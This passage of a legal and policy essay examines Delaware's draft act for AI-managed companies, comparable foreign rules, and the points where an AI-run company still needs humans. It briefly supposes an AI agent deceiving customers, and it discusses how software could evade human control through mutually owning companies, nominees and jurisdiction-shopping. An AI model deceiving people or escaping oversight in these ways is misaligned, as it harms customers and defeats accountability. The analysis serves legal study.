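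Only a legal person can be an agent, so the AIC chapter defines "person" to include an AI agent, but only where the word refers to the manager. An AI manager is then an agent of the company, and its acts bind the company as Imani's would.

This lets software hold an office in the company without giving it property or rights of its own. The company owns the assets and owes the debts. The operating agreement binds the AI agent, but only the company and its owner can enforce it. The AI must also keep a signed record of its every action, which is easier for a program than for a human manager.

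The owner chooses the AI agent, can change its "structure, abilities, and training" at any time, and can dissolve the company. The operating agreement must summarise how the AI works, and the owner must amend the summary if a change makes it wrong. There is no separate procedure for dismissing the manager, but applicants to the trial must swear that they have the technical ability to shut the agent down.

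An AIC can pursue any lawful purpose except banking. Under the June text, only the owner may start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) wrote in a July article, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction". John Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that builds legal rules into AI systems, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. If a customer of an AI-managed Pinebox refused to pay $600, the June text would let the program send reminders and cut off the customer's storage, but not sue. The text doesn't restrict defending lawsuits in this way, so the program could presumably instruct a law firm to do that.

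### What the member has to do

An AIC has exactly one member, which can be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC, but not another AIC. Membership ends when an individual member dies, a company member is dissolved, or either goes bankrupt.

An AIC without a member dissolves at once. The draft omits the uniform act's 90-day grace period, and the operating agreement cannot change the rule. If the member died or went bankrupt, the member's legal representative may then wind up the company. A member who wants to leave without dissolving the company must transfer the whole interest to someone eligible, and the transfer takes effect only when the public record names the new member.

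The member must also run the business itself whenever there is no AI manager, and appoint another AI agent within 30 days. Pinebox's member would have to do this for the storage business if the developer of its AI model withdrew the model from sale. If the company goes 30 days without an AI agent, a creditor, the Secretary of State or the attorney general can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes, to dissolve the company.

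The most expensive duty is keeping the company "adequately capitalized". A company meets this test only if all of the following are true:

- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has enough capital for the businesses it is in.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its total assets exceed its total liabilities, including contingent ones, plus a minimum capital amount.
- Its cash and near-cash investments at least equal that minimum.

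The draft leaves the minimum to the Secretary of State. Suppose it is $50,000. Pinebox has assets of $200,000, including $80,000 in cash, and owes $100,000, so it passes the last two parts of the test. Then a customer sues it for $70,000 over lost files. If the claim counts in full, Pinebox needs assets of more than $220,000, and its member must put in a little over $20,000. But the draft does not explain how to value a lawsuit that the company may well win. If the claim counted at half its face value, Pinebox would need assets of more than $185,000, which it already has.

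The owner of an ordinary LLC has no such duty. The member of an AIC owes the money to the company, and the company's creditors can enforce the debt. The company also cannot make a payout that would make it fail the test. Pinebox's customers would have more protection under these rules than if Nora had left a program in charge of an ordinary LLC.

### When does the shield fail?

In exchange, the member gets a liability shield, which starts from the same limited liability that an ordinary LLC's owner has.

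A claimant might try to get around the member's liability shield by arguing that the company was only the member's instrument or acted as the member's agent. The draft rules out liability on those grounds alone if the company was adequately capitalised when the harmful act occurred. If it was not, the claimant can make those arguments but still has to prove them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe underfunding as an exception to the shield, which makes the member's liability sound more automatic than it is.

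A member that uses the company for fraud or a "willful violation of law" is liable even if the company is well funded. The definition of "willful" is unusually broad, covering anyone who should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. The member is also liable for allowing business that it knew, or should have known, fell outside the company's stated purpose. If Pinebox's program starts speculating in cryptocurrency and the company's monthly accounts show this, the member could be liable even if it never read them.

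As with any LLC, the member can still be liable for its own conduct. If a customer claimed that the member was negligent in choosing an AI agent known to delete files, the LLC's liability shield would not necessarily block the claim. This matters because an AI agent's mistakes will often relate to how somebody trained, configured or supervised it.

Two law professors have criticised the shield for opposite reasons. Andrew Baker of Berkeley told the Financial Times that it seemed too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In a blog post mentioned in Jenkins's *Alternative Entities* (2026), Ann Lipton questioned whether the form would provide the protection its designers intend.

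The funding rules are one reason to share her doubt. Suppose Pinebox loses a hospital's records and owes it $5 million. Membership alone does not make Pinebox's member liable for that debt. But the member must contribute whatever is needed to keep Pinebox adequately capitalised, which would now be nearly $5 million, and the hospital, as a creditor, can enforce that duty. Read literally, the rules would expose the member to most of the liability that the shield removes.

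A judge might avoid that result by relying on the shield, under which the member is not liable for the company's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". It is unclear whether the shield or the funding duty would prevail. A sensible investor would hesitate to become a member if the funding duty did. If the shield did, Baker's criticism would be stronger, and the value of a claim against an AIC would depend heavily on the minimum that the Secretary of State chooses.

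### What an AI agent knows and intends

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or meant. In *Quoine*, a case about a trading program, the Singapore judges considered the programmer's state of mind. Under the Delaware draft, a court would look at the software instead, and presume that both the AI agent and the company know any fact the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive from" its structure, abilities and training.

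It would also presume that the agent intended whatever it did or told someone else to do, and the consequences that an ordinarily prudent individual could reasonably have foreseen.

These rules could reverse the outcome of a case like *Quoine*. If an AIC's agent sold ether at 250 times the market rate, it would almost certainly have the market rate in its data and could infer that the buyer had made a mistake. The company would then count as knowing about the mistake, whatever its programmer was thinking when he wrote the code.

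The presumption about knowledge may be too broad for modern AI models. A general-purpose model has learned from an enormous amount of text and can work out a great deal from it when asked the right question. If an obscure engineering paper in its training data described a fault in one kind of storage drive, Pinebox might count as knowing about the fault even though the agent had never connected the paper to its own drives. The company could presumably rebut the presumption, but the draft doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. Pinebox's records would help show what the agent did, but they would be less useful for showing what it could have worked out.

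Both presumptions apply to the agent, and the one about knowledge also applies to the company, but neither applies to the member. A program could therefore deceive customers and make the company liable for fraud, while the member, which knew nothing, keeps its limited liability. The customers could collect from the company's assets and perhaps enforce the funding duty. To hold the member directly liable, they would need to show that the member used the company for the fraud or was otherwise at fault.

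### A supervised trial

AICs would at first exist only inside the sandbox. A committee with ten voting members would decide who gets in. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the attorney general, the chief justice and the head of Delaware's AI Commission would sit on it. The governor would appoint two lawyers and two people with AI experience, and the Secretary would appoint the other two members. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide on an application.

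Applicants would describe what they want to test, its risks and how they would wind it down. They could also ask for exemptions from specific state laws, regulations and licensing rules. The agency that enforces a rule could refuse to waive it, and nobody could get an exemption from criminal or consumer-protection law. Allan Kyle, a member of the AI Commission, told Spotlight Delaware that he could not foresee which rules applicants would ask to be exempted from.

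Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose that it is part of a temporary test and that the state does not endorse it, and explain how to complain. The other party would accept that disputes go to the Court of Chancery.

An AIC's customers would apparently all have to be organisations. It may test its service only with a "counterparty", meaning an "entity" that does business with it, and the sandbox chapter defines "entity" to exclude individuals. Pinebox could store files for a dentist's company but not for the dentist personally, and Larkspur could not rent a kayak to a tourist. This may be a drafting slip, since other parts of the text refer to consumer complaints. The limit would make some sense for a first trial, because businesses can usually judge the risk of dealing with a lightly tested company better than consumers can.

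The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary designates, would administer the trial and could suspend a participant immediately. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that officials could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC. Under the draft, the administrator could also order dissolution without going to court if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was breaking the law or acting in a way "contrary to public policy". The participant could appeal to the committee but no further.

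The sandbox would start within six months of the bill's enactment and last 30 months, with each participant having up to 24 months to complete its test. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. An AIC would formally have "perpetual duration", but one formed in the sandbox could count on only a couple of years.

Outsiders might not learn much in the meantime. Quinn (2026) points out in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that under the draft, Delaware's freedom of information law would not cover the records that participants give the committee. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test, but if that test ran to the end of the trial, the act could expire before the report was due.

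### Who is behind the member?

During the sandbox trial, only an entity organised under Delaware law can be the member of an AIC, because only such an entity can apply and the applicant must become the member. The company chapter itself allows either a person or an entity, as news reports say, but Nora could not be Pinebox's member during the trial. She would first have to form a company, say Fernhill LLC, and make Fernhill the member.

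Ordinary LLC rules apply to Fernhill. A human or another company could own it, and its operating agreement could require it to do whatever a program determines. The draft does not require a human to own Fernhill, manage it or be able to overrule its decisions. This is the main weakness in the idea that an AIC always has someone responsible behind it.

Once Pinebox AIC is running, Nora could even use this gap to withdraw, by transferring her ownership of Fernhill to Pinebox. The two companies would then own each other. The ban on one AIC being a member of another would not apply, because Fernhill is an ordinary LLC. Pinebox could own Fernhill because an AIC may own property if that fits its stated purpose. Pinebox's public certificate would name Fernhill as its member both before and after the change. Fernhill's duty to keep Pinebox funded would be worth nothing, since its only asset would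 be Pinebox.

The sandbox committee could stop this. Applicants have to show that they have adequate capital of their own, disclose any criminal convictions of their key personnel, and supply whatever else the committee asks for. The committee could admit only companies with a human owner and require them to report any change. If it found out about Nora's circle of companies later, it would have ample grounds to end the test.

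But these safeguards are part of the trial. According to Spotlight Delaware, Patibanda-Sanchez has said the state hopes to make the AIC Act permanent law if the trial goes well. If the legislature then kept the company chapter as drafted but dropped the committee, nobody would screen the owners of new AICs.

The company chapter does require one living human, a "member representative" whom the member designates to act on its behalf. The registered agent keeps this person's contact details and forwards legal papers to them. By accepting the appointment, the representative agrees that Delaware's courts have jurisdiction over them in lawsuits about the company.

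Anyone who signs a public filing affirms under penalty of perjury that it is accurate, and can owe damages for a statement they knew to be false. A human representative who signs for Fernhill therefore has a reason to check its name and address. But the representative does not have to own any part of the business, understand the AI or be able to switch it off, and does not owe the company's debts.

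A founder could therefore appoint a nominee as representative, someone who appears in the records but acts on another's instructions. If Fernhill does what the program determines, those instructions could come from the program. The representative would then resemble the trustee Solum imagined in 1992, who keeps the position mainly to sign. Unlike a trustee, who owes duties to the beneficiaries, the representative would have no duty under the draft to supervise anything.

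| | LLC under the uniform act | Wyoming DAO LLC | Delaware AIC, as drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can manage it | Its members, or a manager who is a legal person | Its members, with or without smart contracts | An AI agent |
| If it has no members | It dissolves after 90 days, unless the operating agreement overrides this | It must dissolve | It dissolves at once |
| Must a human control it? | No | Yes, at least one | No, but a human must represent the member |
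| Must the owner keep it funded? | No | No | Yes |

Wyoming's rule tests whether a human ultimately controls the company, but it doesn't guarantee creditors any money. Delaware's draft provides for money and a named owner, but it has no test for who controls that owner. A legislature could combine the two safeguards by requiring the member of an AIC, or whoever ultimately controls it, to be a natural person.

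### The dispute over the draft

Delaware's interest in the idea dates from a 2025 joint resolution that began work towards an AI sandbox. The Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) acknowledged that the sandbox "requires actual legislation to become reality". In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban posted that some state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency tied to an ordinary one. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied "On it!"

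Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would fail and that it would be better to "wrap AI in legal form", so that people harmed by an autonomous system have a defined entity to bring claims against. They want to test the form under supervision, and they warn that the business would otherwise move offshore. Nay had argued in a 2023 essay in *Science* that the law of several states might already let an AI operate a company with no person in charge.

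Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the bill, made a similar case in June. He said that Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms and that no clear party was accountable when such agents went wrong. This overstates the problem, because American law already treats a company as the party to contracts it makes through an AI agent. Air Canada also had to pay for its chatbot's mistake. It can be hard to decide who is at fault when an agent injures a stranger, but an AIC would settle only part of that question.

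An AIC could also leave an injured party worse off. A claimant can collect from all of a large company's assets if the company runs an AI agent itself, but may be limited to the AIC's assets if the company runs the agent through an AIC. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, worries about this "outsourcing liability" and called the idea "a solution in search of a problem", according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*. Patibanda-Sanchez has replied that the state is trying to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it.

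John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the bill's main drafter, compares the liability shield to that of any limited liability company. The comparison is reasonable, since a large company can already put an AI agent in charge of a subsidiary LLC's daily business and rely on ordinary limited liability. An AIC would protect its owner more clearly than that subsidiary would, but it would also have to hold a minimum amount of capital and disclose what it is to everyone it deals with. Creditors might prefer the AIC if the required capital were high enough.

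Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY there was "no overarching regulatory plan" for the harm these companies might cause. When asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz chuckled, said "fair enough", and added that he did not think a company would do that in practice. The committee could reject such an application and federal law would still apply, but the company chapter itself excludes only banking.

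Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thinks it would be irresponsible for the state to ignore AI-run companies, because so many businesses form there. The state also has a financial interest, since taxes and fees on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the June meeting that a new form would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

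Her office would promote the new form, chair the committee, run the trial, set the minimum capital and collect the fees. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the public-private partnership that is developing the framework. The Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai or what written agreements they had. All this is a good reason to publish more of the trial's records than the draft requires, though it doesn't show that the draft is bad.

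On October 26, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, raised similar concerns in a letter asking Meyer for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. Comer's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, announced an investigation into the "potential for harm" and "lack of transparency". According to TechSpot, he warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI, and Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Comer will soon lose the chair because Democrats won the House in November. His successor will be Robert Garcia, according to *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (Sprunt, 2026), and Garcia could drop or continue the inquiry.

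No legislator had introduced the bill by November 19, according to Quinn. Lawmakers could take it up when they return in January 2027. Because the bill would impose a tax, three-fifths of the members of each house must vote for it to pass.

### Argentina's non-human corporations

Argentina's bill, which has gone to the Senate, differs from Delaware's draft most sharply on who is liable for the company's debts. Under Delaware's draft, the member would normally lose only what it has to put into the company. The Argentine bill would give unlimited liability to the promoter, the person who sets the company up. If Nora set up Pinebox in Argentina as its promoter and the company lost the hospital's records, the hospital could pursue her savings as well as the company's assets.

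That would remove the main reason most people form a company, and it might deter small founders more than large ones. It would also give the promoter a strong reason to keep the power to stop the program. A founder who walked away, as Nora wants to, would give up control but still bear the losses. But the rule protects creditors only as far as the promoter can pay, so a promoter with no assets would offer them little more than Fernhill would.

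In civil-law countries such as Argentina, a company's legal representative is normally the person whose signature binds it and who answers for it in dealings with courts and officials. This is a more substantial role than that of Delaware's member representative, who acts for the owner while the AI agent acts for the company. Even so, the human representative could sign whatever the software proposed, and unlimited liability would then do more than the signature to ensure that someone was paying attention.

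## Can one state insist on humans if others do not?

A state can require a human behind every company it charters, but it normally has to recognise companies that other places charter under looser rules. It can still set conditions on what those companies do within its borders. These conditions most affect businesses that need premises, licences or a bank account there, and least affect those that operate entirely online.

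### Whose law governs a foreign company?

Suppose Nora forms Pinebox, her automated storage business, in a state that allows companies without members, and Pinebox leases a server room in Chicago. Suppose Illinois also requires every Illinois company to have a human in control. Illinois would still treat Pinebox as a legal person because of the internal affairs doctrine, the rule that a company's internal governance follows the law of the place that chartered it. In a 2009 case that LoPucki quotes, a California court explained that a company could face conflicting demands if several states governed its dealings with its directors and owners.

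Illinois has written the internal affairs doctrine into its corporation statute. Officials there cannot turn away a corporation from another state or country merely because the rules on internal affairs are different there. The uniform LLC act has a similar rule.

| Question about Pinebox | Whose law usually applies |
|---|---|
| Does it exist, and does it need members? | Its home state's |
| Must a human control it? | Its home state's |
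| Do its owners owe its debts? | Its home state's |
| Must it register and name an agent to receive lawsuits? | Illinois' |
| Which licences does it need, and what tax does it owe on its Chicago business? | Illinois' |
| Has it misled customers in Illinois? | Illinois' |

If Pinebox stops paying rent, the landlord can sue it in Illinois and seize the servers. But an Illinois court cannot dissolve Pinebox, since only its home state can do that.

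Illinois could go further if it changed its statute. An American state may refuse to let a company formed elsewhere do local business, or attach conditions, as long as it does not improperly interfere with interstate commerce. Illinois could make human control a condition of operating a server room in Chicago, but it would have much less power over a Pinebox that only sold storage online to people in Illinois. Judges can also refuse to apply another state's law if it violates a strong public policy of their own state, although a difference between the two laws is not enough by itself. A judge in Utah would have more support for refusing than one in Illinois, because Utah has banned government bodies from recognising legal personhood in AI.

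Some places depart from the doctrine. California applies several of its own governance rules to companies based mainly there, but these cover things like shareholder meetings and director elections, which have little relevance to a company run by software. Several European countries have a stricter "real seat" rule. A business with its administrative centre in one of these countries must incorporate there, or the courts will treat it as unincorporated.

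European Union law limits the real seat rule. In the *Centros* case of 1999, the European Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company just because the company did all its business in Denmark. British companies lost this protection when Britain left the EU. A memberless company that did not satisfy the real seat rule might be unable to own anything, since it would have no owners for a court to treat as partners.

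### LoPucki's four premises

LoPucki uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a legal entity that an algorithm controls without any human controllers. The algorithm must make the entity's decisions by itself, and its creator must no longer be able to modify it. His argument that no single government can prevent such entities has four premises:

1. Algorithms can control most kinds of company in most countries.
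2. Companies can easily change the law that governs them.
3. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they charter.
4. Governments compete for the revenue from charters, so they resist stricter rules.

Bayern assumed that a legislature could simply amend its LLC act if it disliked memberless companies. LoPucki replies that founders would then form their companies in another jurisdiction. He concludes that rules against algorithmic entities could not work until nearly every jurisdiction adopted them.

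### How many kinds of company could software control?

LoPucki tested the first premise on Delaware's corporation law. Directors there must be human, but another part of the same section lets a corporation's certificate assign management to someone other than a board. He formed BA 230 Corporation with an LLC as its manager and no board. Delaware accepted an annual report that named no director and still listed the corporation as in good standing in August 2017. The filing office did not object, though a court might.

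He also studied company law in eight places outside the United States. None allowed a company without members, but all let one company be a member of another. Only the Cayman Islands and the Ras Al Khaimah free trade zone in the United Arab Emirates required no human at all. The other six (Britain, China, Germany, India, Japan and Switzerland) required at least one human director or representative.

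LoPucki answers that an algorithm could hire people who do as they are told. He notes that two individuals were each listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies. But a hired director can refuse an instruction or resign, and LoPucki cites investigators who found that front men usually confess when the police confront them. His first premise is convincing for American LLCs, where Bayern's design of two companies that own each other needs no human. It is weaker for most of the countries he studied, because a person there could still interfere.

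Legislatures have since moved in different directions. Wyoming now requires human control of its DAO companies, while Delaware's draft would allow an AI manager.

### Can a company escape by moving?

A company can change its governing law in several ways without moving its business. Pinebox could form a new company in the Cayman Islands, sell its assets to it and dissolve. It could also merge with a foreign company or convert into one where the law permits. Delaware and Nevada also let a foreign company register as a local one while it continues to exist in its own country, so it has another legal home if its government turns hostile. Six of LoPucki's eight jurisdictions offered companies at least one way in and one way out, while China and Japan offered neither.

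An algorithm could also spread its risk by running companies in several jurisdictions. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 percent chance of banning algorithmic entities. If an algorithm had a company in each, one would survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one company survived would be 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 percent. The chance would be lower if governments copied each other or acted together.

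However, the server room stays in Chicago whichever law governs Pinebox. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize whatever a company leaves within its borders. The second premise is right about company law, but it matters less for a business with valuable local assets.

### Do governments know who is in control?

The rules on disclosing a company's beneficial owner have changed the most since 2018. The beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls the company, perhaps through other companies. LoPucki wrote that probably no American state required companies to disclose who this person was. He also described an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent did not ask for any identity document.

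A disclosure rule would force an algorithmic entity to disclose that it is one or name a false owner. LoPucki thought Congress was unlikely to pass such a rule, and cited a forecast that gave an earlier bill a 1 percent chance. But Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act on January 1, 2021. Its reporting rule took effect in 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

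The Treasury suspended enforcement of beneficial ownership reporting against American companies in March 2025. Later that month it exempted them, which left about 20,000 foreign companies still required to report. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already supplied. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the old requirement burdensome for "millions of law-abiding business owners".

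Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October to restore the requirement and stop the deletion. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* explains that American companies remain exempt in the meantime. Opponents have also challenged the act itself. A federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025, and the challengers petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court in April 2026, according to the Court's docket for *National Small Business United v. Bessent* (2026).

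The remaining American rule would not reliably reveal an algorithmic entity. A foreign company that registers in a US state must report its foreign beneficial owners but may omit American ones. An offshore company controlled only by software might therefore report no owners, and its report would look the same as that of a company owned only by Americans.

Europe has kept its registers but restricted who can see them. In 2015 the EU told its members to create them, according to Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026). A court ruling later ended public access, and a new directive gives access to people with a "legitimate interest", such as journalists who investigate money laundering. Law360 (2025) reported that 11 countries, including Germany and Italy, had missed the directive's first deadline in July 2025. Governments had until July 2026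 to improve the registers and have until July 2027 for most of the directive's other provisions, according to eucrim's *New Anti-Money Laundering Directive (AMLD 6)*. Kyckr, a company that sells business data, found in *EU UBO register access for obliged entities 2025* that 23 of the 27 countries had made the new access lawful but that only 44.4 percent of the registers provided it in practice.

The EU has also adopted a common definition of a beneficial owner. Baker McKenzie's *European Union new UBO rules come into force* (2026) explains that it covers anyone who holds at least 25 percent of a company, and that companies must separately check who controls them by other means. Suppose five friends each own 20 percent of a company run by a program that none of them can overrule. None of them is a beneficial owner under either test. In such cases, EU rules have the company name its senior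 managers instead, even though they may not control it.

The Financial Action Task Force, through which governments coordinate their rules against money laundering, sets the international standard that each country should have accurate and timely information about beneficial owners. In 2022 it tightened the standard to require a register or an equally efficient alternative. But the standard is not binding law, and it is based on the assumption that a human ultimately controls every company, so an official who found no human would probably conclude that the company was hiding one.

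LoPucki's third premise is therefore still true of the United States, where the federal government began to collect the information but soon stopped. It is less true of Europe, which has registers, although many of them work badly.

### Does competition for charters prevent reform?

Company fees and taxes supplied about 27 percent of Delaware's budget in 2004, by LoPucki's figures, and the share has grown since. The state therefore has good reason to keep companies happy. In 2025, after several prominent companies announced plans to incorporate elsewhere, Delaware legislators introduced Senate Bill 21. CoastTV reported that the bill gave controlling shareholders more legal protection and narrowed other shareholders' access to company records.

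But competition has not prevented every stricter rule. Wyoming tries to attract DAOs, yet it made its DAO law stricter in 2022. The attorneys general of Delaware and Nevada, two states known for selling charters, have joined the lawsuit to restore federal ownership reporting, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). A federal rule applies in every state, so neither state would lose company registrations to the other by supporting it.

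More than two dozen Republican attorneys general urged the Supreme Court in June to review the Corporate Transparency Act, arguing that regulating corporations is a matter for the states, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026). If they won, LoPucki's fourth premise would be much stronger, because each state would again have to act alone.

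### What a large market can demand

LoPucki is probably right that one government cannot prevent algorithmic entities from existing. But a government with a large market may care more about whether they can do business there, and it can set conditions on access to that market without changing any other government's company law.

Banks are the most obvious place to do this. In an earlier experiment that LoPucki describes, the political scientist J.C. Sharman asked 54 firms in 22 countries to set up a company and a bank account. Seventeen were willing to provide an anonymous company, but only two of those could also provide an anonymous bank account. But the banks' checks were not always strict. One of the five largest American banks opened an online account for Sharman's Nevada company after seeing a scan of his driving licence, which showed an old address.

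Bisanz and colleagues point out that American banks must still collect information about the beneficial owners of certain companies that open accounts. The Treasury has to revise that rule to fit its narrower reporting requirements, which may weaken it. For now, the rule can affect Pinebox even if its home state collects no information about its owners.

The United States has used access to its market to pressure offshore businesses before. Since 2001 it has generally barred American banks from keeping accounts for foreign shell banks, which have no physical presence in any country. A small island can still charter such a bank, but it cannot have an account in New York. Under a 2010 tax law, a foreign bank or investment fund loses 30 percent of certain American income, such as dividends, unless it reports its American customers. More than 100 governments have agreed to help apply that law,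 including the Cayman Islands, where many funds are based.

In both cases, one country changed how foreign companies behaved without controlling how they were formed. This worked partly because almost every bank and large fund needs access to dollars. Illinois has much less to offer, and a small country has even less.

A smaller jurisdiction can at least require companies to disclose who owns them. New York's LLC Transparency Act, in force since January 2026, requires this of LLCs from other countries that register to do business in the state, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. A legislature could also make a responsible human a condition of registration, although a company that never registers would escape the requirement.

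### Would a ban send the business offshore?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez defend Delaware's draft partly by warning that AI-run businesses will otherwise move "offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of any court". LoPucki makes the same argument about mobility but wants governments to stop competing for charters, whereas Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez want Delaware to compete by offering a supervised product.

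Their prediction is plausible for a business that operates online and takes payment in cryptocurrency. Pinebox could register in the Marshall Islands, which has its own DAO law, and sell storage to anyone willing to trust it. But a founder who wanted to avoid scrutiny would not apply to Delaware's supervised trial either.

Such a founder also has little reason to leave the United States. An ordinary American LLC no longer has to report its owners to the Treasury, but a foreign company registered in an American state may have to. If Delaware banned AI managers, Nora could form an LLC in another state and write the program into its operating agreement.

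The businesses most likely to use Delaware's new form need American customers, banks and courts. They would lose a lot by moving to a place that American banks distrust, so Delaware can probably require more of them, such as a human owner, than the risk of their leaving suggests.

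## Where does an AI-run company still need a person?

An AI-run company in the United States needs people mostly to deal with the tax office, banks, licensing bodies and courts. Company law itself requires very little human involvement, and a nominee can provide it. These outside institutions mostly require someone with real authority or a particular skill, although some check only at the start.

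### From formation to the first paid invoice

Suppose Nora forms Pinebox, her automated storage business, under the uniform LLC act and wants it to run without her. A design studio becomes its first customer and owes it $60. Pinebox may need a human at each of these steps before it has the money:

| Step | What the rule asks for | For how long | Would a nominee do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing the certificate | A signature from an organizer, which can be a company | Once | Yes |
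| Registered agent | A person or company with an address in the state | Continuously | Yes |
| Federal tax number | A human who controls the company | At application, with changes reported within 60 days | No |
| Bank account | At least one human with real responsibility for running the company | At opening, and later if the bank asks | Not lawfully, but one might get through |
| Licences | Depends on the trade | Usually as long as the company trades | Seldom, where the law requires a skill |
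| Suing a customer who doesn't pay | Usually a licensed lawyer | Until the case ends | No |

The first two steps hardly involve a human, and firms sell both services cheaply. Section 18-104 of Delaware's LLC act also requires every LLC there to give its registered agent the name and telephone number of a natural person who can receive messages. The company can designate anyone, and that person needs no power over it.

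The tax number is harder to get honestly. Companies apply for it from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Form SS-4, which asks for a "responsible party", meaning whoever ultimately owns or effectively controls the company. Since 2019, almost every applicant has had to name an individual, and the IRS does not accept nominees. Nora qualifies while she is Pinebox's only member. Once she has withdrawn and nobody can overrule the program, no individual fits the description.

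But Nora can apply for the number before she leaves. Pinebox would then have 60 days to report a new responsible party, but its number would not lapse if it failed to do so. The IRS mainly warns that a company with outdated details may miss notices about tax it owes. The requirement is therefore ongoing, but in practice it is mostly a check when the company applies.

Pinebox would also fit badly into the income tax rules, which classify an LLC by its number of owners. By default, the IRS ignores an LLC with one owner and taxes the owner instead, and it treats an LLC with several owners as a partnership. The rules have no default for an LLC with none. Before she leaves, Nora could choose to have Pinebox taxed as a corporation, but the regulations don't address whether that choice would still apply after she left. As a corporation for tax purposes, Pinebox would need an authorised officer to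 sign a tax return every year.

An AI-run company may also need a person to satisfy its bank. The Treasury stopped collecting ownership reports from American companies, but its separate customer due diligence rule still applies to banks. Under that rule, a bank must identify any individual who owns at least 25 percent of a company, if there is one. For an ordinary LLC, it must also identify one individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" the company, such as a chief executive or treasurer. The rule already allows for customers without owners, since nonprofit corporations don't have to name any, but they must still name a person who manages them.

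This individual doesn't need to own anything or have the final say. Pinebox could hire Imani as its treasurer, make her responsible for its payments and taxes, and still let the program make every business decision. It could then truthfully name her in answer to the bank's question, though probably not the IRS's. Naming a nominee who does nothing would be false, and lying to a bank to open an account can be a federal crime. A plausible nominee might still get through, because the bank may normally rely on the company's certification unless it has reason to doubt it.

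If Imani later quit and nobody told the bank, the account might keep working for years, or it might stop working the first time the bank had a question and could find nobody to answer it. Someone who lends their name to a company can also end up owing money. If Pinebox had employees, anyone responsible for sending the government the tax withheld from their wages could owe that tax personally if they wilfully failed to pay it.

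Pinebox needs almost no licences to store files, but other businesses need more. A building contractor in California must have a qualifying individual who supervises the work, and the state can discipline someone who lends a licence without supervising. A California café that serves fresh food needs an owner or employee who has passed a food safety exam, so it can comply by hiring a barista who has passed.

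Pinebox earns its first $60 if the studio pays the invoice, but it needs a human again to sue if the studio refuses. In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), the US Supreme Court restated the old rule that a corporation can appear in federal court only through a licensed lawyer, and a federal appeals court applied the rule to a single-member LLC in *Lattanzio v. COMTA* (2007). State courts generally have similar rules, with exceptions for small claims. California's small claims court normally doesn't allow lawyers, but a company must still send an employee or someone in a similar position. The law firm Nora hired in advance could handle a larger case for as long as Pinebox paid it.

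None of these people has to be an owner, and Pinebox could pay most of them as employees or contractors. Delaware's draft for AI-managed companies would also require a human on the paperwork, but only one, according to *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (Cawley, 2026).

### What a software wallet avoids

A cryptocurrency wallet is software that holds a private key, and whoever has the key can spend the money. Any program can create a wallet in seconds without giving a name. Bitcoin's price moves too much for routine bills, but stablecoins are tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Pinebox could take $60 in stablecoins from the studio and pay its storage supplier with them, and no bank would ask who controls the company.

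Pinebox legally owns the money in the wallet, even if the program has the only copy of the key. Pinebox also owes tax on its profits and can lose a lawsuit. It still can't use stablecoins to pay a supplier that accepts only cards or bank transfers. To get dollars, it will normally have to go through an exchange that checks its customers' identities.

A stablecoin's issuer can also freeze it. Circle, the issuer of USDC, can block any address from moving its tokens, and it did so in August 2022 after the US Treasury sanctioned the Tornado Cash service. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 federal law that takes effect by January 2027, requires American issuers to be technically able to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to. Bitcoin has no issuer, so Pinebox would have to choose between a stable price and money that no company can freeze.

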